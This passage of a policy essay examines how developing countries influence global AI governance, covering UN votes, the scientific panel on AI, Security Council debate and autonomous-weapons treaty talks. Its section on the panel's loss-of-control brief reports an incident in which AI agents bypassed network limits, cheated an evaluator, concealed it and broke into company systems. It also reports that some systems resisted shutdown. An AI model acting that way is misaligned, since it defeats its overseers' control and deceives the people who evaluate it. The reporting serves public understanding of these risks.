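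The only known shipments under this procedure went from Canada to Rwanda. Rwanda notified the WTO in July 2007, and the company Apotex sent HIV tablets in 2008 and 2009. The order was for 15.6 million tablets, enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year. Apotex said the process was too complicated to repeat. By 2021 WTO members had made the procedure a permanent part of TRIPS. Bolivia tried to use it that year to import Covid-19 vaccines from another Canadian manufacturer, but the company never received a licence.

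HIV treatment spread even though the campaign achieved almost nothing through the procedure itself. About 400,000 people in low- and middle-income countries were receiving HIV drugs in 2003, and more than 30 million people worldwide are today. Indian generics, which most buyers could obtain without the procedure, supplied most of the drugs that donors bought. Several governments, including Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, issued compulsory licences, and others used the possibility of issuing one to bargain for lower prices. American and other donor money paid for much of the treatment. The declaration probably helped by making it politically harder to punish countries that bought generics, though nobody knows how many patients got treatment because of it.

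Here, too, a great power changed its conduct, but the change was fairly easy. The United States had to tolerate what other countries were doing, without having to restrain its own companies at home, where they could charge the same prices as before.

### Which precedent AI resembles

Developing countries had two advantages over ozone that they lack over AI. They could make ozone-depleting chemicals without outside help, and they were likely to make enough to defeat the treaty. Southern data centres need American permission for their chips, and they would add too little compute to defeat a treaty. The United States and China have about 82% of the world's AI compute. If a treaty made them halve it, the world total would fall by 41%, and the first gigawatt of data-centre capacity in Abu Dhabi would offset less than one percentage point of that fall.

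But the comparison with CFCs may mislead, because the danger from AI doesn't build up as they do. A single dangerous model could cause a catastrophe, however much other countries had cut back. In this respect AI is more like nuclear weapons. One country with a large data centre and no rules could matter as much as twenty, which would give it leverage over any agreement to restrict training. At present very few Southern countries would have that leverage, probably the United Arab Emirates first, and the United States could reduce it by stopping chip deliveries.

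For most of the others, the closest precedent is nuclear weapons, which other countries held. Countries without them could vote and could embarrass the nuclear powers, and they won promises that the powers interpreted as they liked. The only valuable thing they could offer was a promise not to build bombs. A similar promise about AI is worth little from a country that could not build a dangerous system anyway. The promise would become more valuable if building such a system became cheaper, so a government that expects this should be wary of making it permanent, as the NPT's members did in 1995. A ten-year promise would let the government ask, before renewing it, what the leading powers had done in return.

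The medicines campaign is probably the best guide to what developing countries could win soonest. It is easier to get a powerful state to tolerate wider access to a technology than to get it to limit its own use of it. Southern governments could ask for cheaper computing power or the right to adapt published models, and developers who want new customers might well agree. Those countries would benefit, but wider access would not by itself lower the risk of a catastrophe, and could raise it slightly if it spread dangerous capabilities.

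The small islands' success is more encouraging for countries that want restraint. An AI equivalent of their warming limit might be an agreed level of capability above which no developer may train a model without outside inspection. To repeat the islands' success, a group of vulnerable states would need a scientific body able to identify that level, and allies among the countries that build the models. The islands had both by 2015, after 25 years of effort, but warming has since passed their limit.

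Developing countries' success over ozone and medicines also depended on powerful countries wanting an agreement. India and China could hold out for a fund because the United States and the Europeans wanted them in the Montreal Protocol, and African states could delay a trade round because others were eager to begin it. As long as the United States opposes global rules for AI, a Southern government that refuses to join an AI treaty is withholding participation that the United States has not asked for. Proposals for AI treaties modelled on these agreements have to address US opposition before Southern countries can use their participation as leverage.

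## Votes and expert panels at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly offers Southern governments a different route from treaty bargaining, because a majority of states can act there without American consent.

### What a majority can do in the General Assembly

Each of the Assembly's 193 members has one vote, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has as much voting power as India. Most resolutions need a simple majority of the states that vote yes or no, but those on what the UN Charter calls important questions, such as peace and security or the budget, need two-thirds. No state has a veto. The Group of 77 has 134 members, or 69% of the Assembly, so it could pass almost any resolution if all its members voted together.

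The General Assembly can bind its members on the UN's own affairs, mainly the budget, but on nearly everything else it can only recommend. If it passed a resolution requiring outsiders to inspect every large AI training run, a company in California would have no new legal duty.

A majority can still create a body and appoint its members, order a study, open treaty negotiations, or put a question to the International Court of Justice, as Vanuatu's supporters did on climate change.

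African governments used this power on tax. The rules for taxing multinational companies had mostly come from the OECD, which has no African members. The Assembly's Second Committee handles economic questions and includes every UN member. In 2023 it voted on a text that stressed universal tax cooperation and the needs of developing countries, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions*. A year later Nigeria's delegate introduced another text on behalf of the African states, which received 125 votes in favour, according to the United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions*. Negotiations on a tax convention began in early 2025. The United States walked out almost at once, and the other countries continued.

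The largest contributors also have some control through money. The United States is supposed to pay 22% of the UN's regular budget and China about 20%, so a body that the majority created can run short of funds if either pays late.

### From the Global Digital Compact to a panel and a dialogue

The UN's two AI bodies grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that governments adopted in September 2024. Zambia and Sweden led the final negotiations. On the day of adoption, Russia tried to amend the Pact for the Future, which includes the Compact as an annex. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved to set the amendment aside, and the General Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7.

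The plan came from a 39-member advisory group that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set up in 2023, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. Anthony Ohemeng-Boamah, who writes on African development, lists the group's seven proposals in the Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI*. They were a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on standards, a network for building skills, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office within the UN. In the Compact, governments committed to the panel and the dialogue. They only asked Guterres for options for voluntary financing of the fund, which poorer countries had most reason to want.

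Costa Rica and Spain then led nearly a year of talks on the details. The Assembly adopted the resulting resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had kept its main demands, including capacity building and full participation by developing countries. The European Union cared most about the panel's scientific independence, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

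The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. They report every year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, but may not prescribe policy. Their mandate also excludes military uses. They can therefore study loss of control over a commercial system, but not a faulty AI system in a missile-warning network.

The consensus ended when the Assembly had to approve the panel's members. Guterres had picked 40 from more than 2,600 applicants, and on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on his list. The Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine objected to a Russian member,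 Andrei Neznamov. Another 72 member states did not vote, so about 61% of the Assembly voted for the list.

AP (2026) reports that Lauren Lovelace, the American delegate, said her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. American allies in Europe and Asia nevertheless voted for the list, as did Russia and China. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote at all. The majority got what it wanted over the direct objection of the United States, the strongest AI power. Southern states have rarely managed this in any other forum.

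The panel's members come from all five of the UN's regional groups, according to the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, supply two members each, together a tenth of the panel. Mexico's delegate praised the panel's geographic balance and the range of technological development among the members' countries. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The balanced membership makes it harder to dismiss the panel's conclusions as the worries of rich countries, though it does not give Southern governments control, since the experts do not represent their countries.

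The panel started with little money. The Assembly had asked Guterres to support it "within existing resources", and Sherwin Bryce-Pease, a South African journalist, told him there were none. The UN expected to run out of cash in July, the month of the first Dialogue. Guterres replied that he was sure he could find funds for something of such wide interest, according to a United Nations transcript.

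### El Salvador and the Geneva meeting

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. The report covers seven fields, including security, health, farming, jobs, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel says that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down, Rudaw reports. It also says that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but may miss their chance to prevent harm if they wait until the evidence is conclusive, Xinhua reports.

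Delegates discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. El Salvador's UN ambassador, Egriselda López, co-chaired the meeting with Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. Co-chairs organise the preparations and write the summary, which gives a small country some say over what a meeting covers and what the record emphasises. In a UN interview that allAfrica (2026) republished, López stressed the gap between countries with strong infrastructure and research and those that still lack reliable internet. Tammsaar said that the concentration of frontier developers in two countries left other countries with many questions.

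The meeting's format limited what the co-chairs could achieve. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes a plenary with a session for senior officials, a presentation of the panel's report and discussions by theme. Its written product is a summary that no government has to accept. Governments will negotiate later, when the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, planned for New York in 2027, consult them on "common understandings on priority areas for international AI governance". That will be nearly three years after the Compact, and governments will only be agreeing on which subjects matter most.

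El Salvador will not lead those consultations. New co-chairs had taken over by November 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

### The panel's brief on loss of control

In September the panel examined a real case of AI systems escaping their limits. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was training and testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models. No person directed the individual steps, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and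 the Risk of Losing Human Control*. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its brief on the OpenAI incident on 21 September, the day before the General Assembly's debate opened. Researchers had long thought that loss of control would require an AI to have a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that all three were present in the OpenAI case.

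Part of the panel's explanation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel is more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they have done. Better security at one company would not solve this problem. A safeguard that works today might fail against a more capable agent that understands it and plans around it.

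The panel gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It concludes that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones, but it does not predict that people will fail to do so. It reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for governments. It makes no recommendations, although dpa-AFX's headline suggests otherwise.

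The panel notes that AI failures can cross borders, and that no single country or organisation sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. This conclusion is especially useful to countries without frontier AI. Kenya or Fiji, for example, could cite it when asking for a reporting system open to every state, unlike the American-Chinese channel.

The panel had to rely on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models. It cannot order a company to hand over records, so countries that depend on the panel for information would learn little about an incident that a developer kept secret.

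Still, the brief entered the political debate quickly. Guterres issued a statement supporting it on the day of its release, according to dpa-AFX. When he opened the General Assembly's debate on 22 September, he pointed to the panel's work and asked the countries that lead in AI to share information about safety risks and cooperate on testing, ITWeb reports. He also called for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework.

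### The Security Council session of September 2026

The next day Bengio took the panel's concerns to the UN Security Council. France, which held the Council's monthly presidency, had also invited Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. The Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, but this was its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that such systems make dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge easier to obtain, which would bring them within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

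Both heads of AI companies asked governments to do more. Altman said that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Amodei was more specific, proposing agreements against using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification methods, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). These proposals would cover much of what a state worried about catastrophic risk might want, but they came from a developer, not a Southern government.

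Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that the Council and similar bodies should share good practices and help countries build their own expertise rather than set up a global regulatory scheme (The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Trump had already told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also accused unnamed major powers of trying to keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony", according to the Russian technology outlet CNews (2026).

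Russia's delegate was closer to the American position on who should decide. According to Xinhua, he said people must keep control over AI, but each state should set its own controls, and any international dialogue should work by consensus.

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, spoke mainly about fairness. She objected that developing countries were becoming mere users of foreign technology, and said they should not simply receive standards they had played too little part in shaping. She also warned against repeating the economic imbalances of earlier decades. In the remarks The Straits Times quotes, she asked for a part in making the rules but did not say what they should require of a developer.

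Other developing countries had made similar points when the Council discussed AI a year earlier. Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria's foreign minister said that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary regulations, according to *AI's double-edged sword*, an AP report carried by WSOC-TV. Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Timothy Kabba, raised a concern closer to catastrophic risk. He wanted the Council to help keep human judgement in military uses of AI, so that an AI error would not escalate a conflict.

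Seven of the Security Council's 15 members in 2026 were from the Global South: Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto, so these seven could block one by withholding their votes but could not pass one alone. The veto does not apply to procedural decisions, so with two more votes they could call a meeting on AI incidents or invite a particular expert even if the United States objected.

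They had little to do with this meeting, however. France called it, and the OpenAI incident made it urgent. The meeting was a briefing, so members had no resolution to vote on. Washington and Beijing had been discussing a notification system for AI incidents before the meeting, so their agreement the following day is not evidence that the Council changed their plans.

### The Russian-drafted AI resolution

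On 24 November the General Assembly's Second Committee approved, by only 79 votes to 57, a Russian draft that had seemed to offer the Southern majority an easy win. According to 72News (2026), a Russian news site, the draft's title mentioned support for the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored it with Russia.

The number of abstentions is less certain. Russian outlets, such as the newspaper Kommersant (2026), give 42, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47, citing the UN's press release. The higher figure is more likely to be right because it brings the total to 183 delegations, the same number that took part in a vote on sand and dust storms in the same set of decisions.

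The draft has 13 points. It affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and says that governments should protect human rights throughout a system's life. It also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries, and excludes military uses, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). (Sputnik is a Russian state outlet and relies on the Russian mission's description.)

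Neither Sputnik nor EconoTimes mentions any provision on loss of control, dangerous misuse or the testing of frontier models. The draft would therefore address catastrophic risk only indirectly, by supporting a panel that studies it. That panel already exists and does not need a new resolution to continue. Meeting the demand for wider access could help development a great deal, but it would not make frontier models safer.

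Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted in favour, according to the Russian news agency Nakanune (2026). Mexico also voted in favour, but asked other governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway and Switzerland voted against, as did Paraguay. Ireland spoke against the draft on behalf of the European Union. Zambia, which had helped lead the negotiations on the Compact, abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the second Dialogue.

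The opponents gave different reasons. The American delegate said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland argued that it departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussion had begun. Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. Dmitry Chumakov, the deputy Russian ambassador, dismissed such reasons as excuses for delaying decisions on sharing technology and helping developing countries.

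He also said that most delegations did not believe the opponents, which overstates the result, since the 79 supporters were 43% of the delegations that took part, counting abstentions. In the same set of decisions, the committee approved a draft on trade and development with 134 votes, so at least 55 countries supported the trade text but not the AI one. The Group of 77 can still win a large majority on economic questions, but Russia's text, which split the supporters of the new AI bodies, did not get one.

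Earlier texts had drawn much broader support, so the November vote made backing for the UN's AI work look more divided than before. In 2024 the Assembly adopted an American and a Chinese resolution on AI without a vote, and about 140 states backed the Chinese one, according to Vedomosti (2026). In 2025 only Argentina and the United States voted against the Second Committee's text on digital technology, with Israel abstaining, according to a United Nations (2025) voting record.

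The General Assembly can address catastrophic risk when sponsors bring it a text on it. In late 2025 it adopted a new resolution on the dangers of integrating AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution doesn't bind any nuclear-armed state, but it covers one way AI could kill millions of people.

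The full Assembly was due to consider the Russian draft in December. The same states sit in both bodies, so the draft will probably pass unless many of those that abstained change their votes.

### Whether these bodies are only symbolic

Before the Geneva Dialogue took place, three policy specialists writing from Asia warned that it could become a "symbolic event" that many people attend and then ignore (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026, *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*). They wanted the meeting to end with a short list of workstreams, named people in charge of them, a reporting schedule and a formal way for outside experts to submit evidence. The format that CADE describes includes little of this.

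They also wanted a permanent workstream on catastrophic risk, with members from every region and the power to commission its own technical assessments. They wrote that policymakers in Asia and the Pacific had made hardly any progress on the subject while trying to keep up with foreign technology. They connected this with capacity building, because if a regulator cannot evaluate a frontier model, a dangerous failure in that country may go unnoticed, which is a problem for other countries too. This is a good reason for the leading powers to pay for training regulators, though a trained regulator in Phnom Penh, for example, would still be detecting failures that began in foreign laboratories.

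Ohemeng-Boamah defends the UN in the Mail & Guardian for what it could do next. He argues that rival powers may not trust each other's laboratories, but they could use a forum open to all of them to agree on tests, reporting rules and the point at which stronger safeguards should apply. He wants African governments to press for mandatory reporting of serious incidents, independent evaluators with real access to models, and a formal voice for countries without frontier laboratories. The majority could vote for all of this, but the evaluators would still need the owner's consent or a US law to get into an American laboratory.

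Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for the Group of 77, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that expert panels can lead to collective action if they balance scientific credibility with political legitimacy, but lose their authority if they lose that balance. Climate change provides the best support for his view. Governments set up the UN's climate science panel in 1988, it published its first report in 1990, and they adopted the climate convention two years later. The small island states could not have made their case for a lower warming limit without the panel's work.

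Governments approve the summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to reject the conclusions later. The AI panel, by contrast, does not need the UN's approval for its findings. That allowed it to publish a brief within about two months of the Hugging Face attack, but no government has endorsed the conclusions, and the United States has never accepted the panel.

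It is therefore too strong to call the panel symbolic, though the criticism is still fair for the Dialogue. The panel has given every government a usable account of a serious incident, and one of its co-chairs, whose appointment the United States opposed, spoke to the Security Council seven months later. Southern votes helped make this influence over the agenda possible. But there is no sign that any developer or leading power has changed a safety practice because of the panel, and the Dialogue has not yet negotiated anything.

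At the 2027 consultations, the Southern majority could put loss of control and incident reporting among the UN's priorities. It could instead vote to limit those priorities to access and training, which the Russian draft suggests many governments might prefer. The United States or Russia can keep a subject off the list if the co-chairs insist on consensus. A list agreed by majority may lack the support of the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute.

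## The negotiations on autonomous weapons

Southern governments split over the Russian AI draft in November 2026, but they have been much more united on weapons that choose their own targets. Governments have discussed limits on these weapons since 2014, longer than on any other use of AI, and many developing countries have asked for binding rules. The talks are therefore a good test of whether a majority of countries can, through years of negotiation, restrain the armies that have the technology.

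### Weapons that choose their own targets

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Once someone switches it on, its sensors and a stored description of the target determine what it hits and when. A drone does not count if its pilot decides when to shoot, and an autonomous weapon need not use AI, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Some warships have carried guns for decades that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. AI lets a weapon identify many more kinds of target but can make its choices harder to predict.

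It is unclear how far armies already use autonomous weapons against people. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, says in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies are deploying them, for example in Ukraine. Experts cited by Al-Monitor (2026) in the same month said nobody had confirmed the use of a fully autonomous weapon to target humans directly. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a person approved a drone's final dive at its target.

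Autonomous weapons are only partly a catastrophic-risk issue. A drone that mistakes a farmer for a soldier does terrible harm, but not on a global scale. These weapons could contribute to a catastrophe if the automated forces of two nuclear-armed states began firing on each other before any officer could intervene, or if swarms of cheap weapons let a small group kill thousands of people.

The General Assembly's resolution on AI in nuclear command systems is closer to catastrophic risk than its resolution on autonomous weapons, but it had less support. It demanded that humans keep control of those systems, and passed in December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. At the same meeting, 164 countries voted for the autonomous weapons resolution.

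### From Geneva to Costa Rica and New York

The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. Governments add a protocol to it for each type of weapon they want to restrict, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia and China, and they decide by consensus.

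In 2013, Pakistan became the first government to call for a ban. The parties held informal meetings from 2014 and set up a group of government experts in 2016. Developing countries were divided at this stage. According to SIPRI, the experts failed to agree on a report in 2021 because some countries, particularly India and Cuba, objected to most of the draft. Cuba had long wanted a ban, whereas India opposed a new treaty. That December, Russia, the United States and others blocked a mandate to negotiate, and the parties let the experts continue without a concrete goal, according to Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021).

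Latin American governments then began to organise outside Geneva. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a regional conference on autonomous weapons, where 32 Latin American and Caribbean states issued a communiqué calling for the urgent negotiation of a binding treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. The leaders of the Ibero-American states, which include Spain and Portugal, endorsed the call a month later, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Caribbean governments adopted a similar position in Trinidad in September 2023, as did West African governments in Sierra Leone in April 2024.

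A conference like this costs a small country little and combines dozens of separate speeches into one regional demand. The conference also helped produce a draft protocol, which 14 delegations submitted to the Geneva experts in 2023. All but Kazakhstan came from the Global South, as the list in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2023) shows.

Supporters also went to the UN General Assembly, where no single state could block them. Austria led this effort, but 11 of the 21 original sponsors of the Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) were from the Global South, including Brazil, Sierra Leone, Sri Lanka and Tonga. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on each text before the full Assembly does. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

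| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Completion of the Geneva draft, with a view to negotiations |
| 2026 | 163–5–9 | due in December | Negotiations on rules |

Small changes in these totals mean little, because the same states vote in both places and some miss a vote. In 2024, for example, five countries, including Botswana and Grenada, added their support in the full Assembly, according to *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. It matters more that support stayed roughly level while the requests became more demanding.

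The positions of the military powers did not improve, however. Russia opposed the resolution in both 2023 and 2026, and China abstained both times. The United States voted for the mild text of 2023 but against the one of 2026, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. India was one of five opponents in 2023, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, but did not vote against the 2026 text. Three years of large majorities did not bring the United States closer to a treaty, though its change of vote probably reflects a new president as much as the new wording.

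### The draft that the experts agreed

In Geneva, meanwhile, the experts had a mandate to agree by the end of 2026 on the elements of a possible instrument, which could be a treaty or a non-binding text. By November 2025, 44 delegations, half of them from the Global South, had jointly declared their support for this work. They are listed in a working paper submitted to the CCW (2025) by Brazil and four European countries. The group included countries with advanced weapons, such as France, Germany and Pakistan.

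The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair later told a UN meeting. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is, says that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply.

Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts to the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer mentions the design and development of these weapons, or whether they are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It covers only the law of armed conflict, not international law as a whole, and leaves out ethics. The remaining text is mostly about how armies use these weapons, with much less about how engineers build them. The parts that were cut would have been the most useful as lessons for governing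 frontier AI.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The parties to the CCW hold a review conference every five years, and at the one that opened on 16 November 2026 they had to decide what to do with the draft. Brazil, Mexico and Panama had joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland and New Zealand in proposing negotiations. They wanted a new protocol within a year, according to Kommersant. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding text.

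For most of the first day, the delegates could not adopt an agenda. Russia objected to letting observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate, though its delegate promised his "full, positive and constructive support". The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, stopped the meeting before noon and was still looking for a solution six hours later, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The dispute led to several formal meetings being cancelled that week, and the parties never reviewed how governments were applying the convention, which was the purpose of the conference.

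Negotiators argued over a few words through the last night and finished after four in the morning on 21 November. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years but did not decide whether it would be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will make a recommendation on that question. According to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*, Thöni said the parties would decide at the end whether the text would be binding, non-binding or a mixture of the two.

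This wording does not open formal negotiations, which the seven countries had asked for, although some accounts, such as ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026), say that it does. Still, the parties moved from collecting possible elements to writing an instrument, and the period is closer to the one year the seven countries wanted than to Washington's five. A diplomat from a country that supports new law called the result "disappointing, but it could have been much worse", according to the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026).

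"Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but under the new timetable governments might still be debating in late 2028 whether to have one.

### Why the consensus rule favours the states that want no treaty

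Under the consensus rule, Panama and Russia can each block a decision, but this power is much more useful to a government that is content with things as they are. If Russia blocked a mandate, the talks would end and its army could continue as before. Panama would have gained nothing by blocking the weak mandate, because the alternative that night was no mandate, which would have ended the talks.

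A government that wants new rules therefore has to accept almost anything that keeps the talks going. Its opponents can ask for concessions, first on the experts' draft and then on the mandate, and can also use up the week on procedure. In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch accuses some states of "weaponizing" consensus in this way.

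Defenders of the rule can reply that a text the military powers accept is more likely to affect what they do. This is a serious argument, but it depends on those powers eventually accepting something. After more than a decade, they have accepted a definition and some general principles, but no limit on any weapon.

The size of the majority also depends on what one counts. Stop Killer Robots lists 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch counts only 76 that want to move to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the CCW. Voting for a resolution in New York is easier than insisting on negotiations in Geneva with Russia and the United States present, so the lower figure is a better guide to how many governments might act.

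### Staying in the forum or leaving it

These governments can continue negotiating in Geneva until 2028 and hope for a binding text. This would keep the military powers in the talks, and the governments could build on an agreed draft. But any of those powers could still reject the final text, after autonomous weapons had been deployed for two more years.

The convention offers another route. Under Article 8, a state can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN secretary-general then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agree, which means at least 65, the secretary-general must call a negotiating conference open to every state. The 70 parties that favour negotiations would be enough, but the proposal would fail if six of them withdrew their support. Article 8 also says that the conference would adopt a protocol the same way governments adopted the original convention, by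 consensus, so Russia would probably claim a veto there too.

The remaining option is for supporters to leave the CCW and negotiate through the General Assembly, as states did for the nuclear ban treaty, or at a conference that any willing government can organise. Such conferences produced the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, after the CCW had disappointed the supporters of both.

In May 1996 the parties to the CCW strengthened its rules on mines and banned a few types, such as anti-personnel mines that detectors cannot find, but left most mines legal. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within about a year to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. Governments wrote the treaty in Oslo in September 1997. The South African diplomat Jacob Selebi chaired the talks, and the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote.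 The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and did not join after the other governments refused. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty.

Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, after talks in the CCW stalled in 2006. More than 100 countries agreed on a ban in Dublin in May 2008. The United States and other large producers then tried to pass weaker rules in the CCW that would have allowed many of the weapons the new treaty banned. In November 2011 a group of 50 countries, with Costa Rica as its spokesman, rejected these rules. The consensus rule now helped these countries, because they could block the weaker rules and still have their own treaty.

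Perhaps the best reason to prepare a separate process, even if nobody wants to start it yet, is that the threat to leave the Geneva talks would be more convincing in 2028 if a host, a draft and a list of willing states were ready. That threat already existed in Geneva and may help explain why the opponents accepted any mandate, though no public evidence shows that it did.

### What the landmine and cluster treaties changed for countries outside them

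In 2021 diplomats told Anews that leaving would achieve little, because dozens of countries would be banning weapons that none of them made. The landmine treaty did not have this problem because many of its members had mines. They have destroyed more than 55 million, and most of the 50 or so countries that once produced mines have stopped.

The treaty's effect on states that didn't join is harder to judge. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991 and stopped making them in 1997. In 2014 it promised not to use them anywhere except Korea. China, which also stayed out, stopped exporting them and cut its stockpile. But the United States had banned exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, when American politicians were already worried about civilian victims. The treaty and this restraint may both have come partly from the same campaign.

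For cluster munitions, the timing more strongly suggests that the treaty influenced American policy. Within weeks of the Dublin agreement, the Pentagon announced that after 2018 it would no longer use cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their bomblets unexploded. It dropped the promise in 2017, but American forces have barely used these weapons since 2003.

This restraint broke down during the war in Ukraine. Russia, which joined neither treaty, has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine and fired cluster munitions at Ukrainian cities. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved a delivery of anti-personnel mines in 2024. The five European withdrawals from the landmine treaty also came during the war. So the treaties probably influenced countries that had not joined them, but mostly while those countries had little need for the weapons.

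An autonomous weapons treaty would face military demand for these weapons from the beginning. Armies in Ukraine want more autonomy in their drones because jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. A treaty without the military powers could still stop its members from building weapons that target people, and it might make banks and suppliers more cautious. These effects would matter because autonomous drones are cheap and dozens of countries could make them, but the treaty would be much less likely to change how Russia fights.

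### How much carries over to frontier AI

Frontier AI is harder to govern than landmines through a treaty that only willing states join. Members of the landmine treaty had mines to destroy, but most members of a frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would have nothing to give up.

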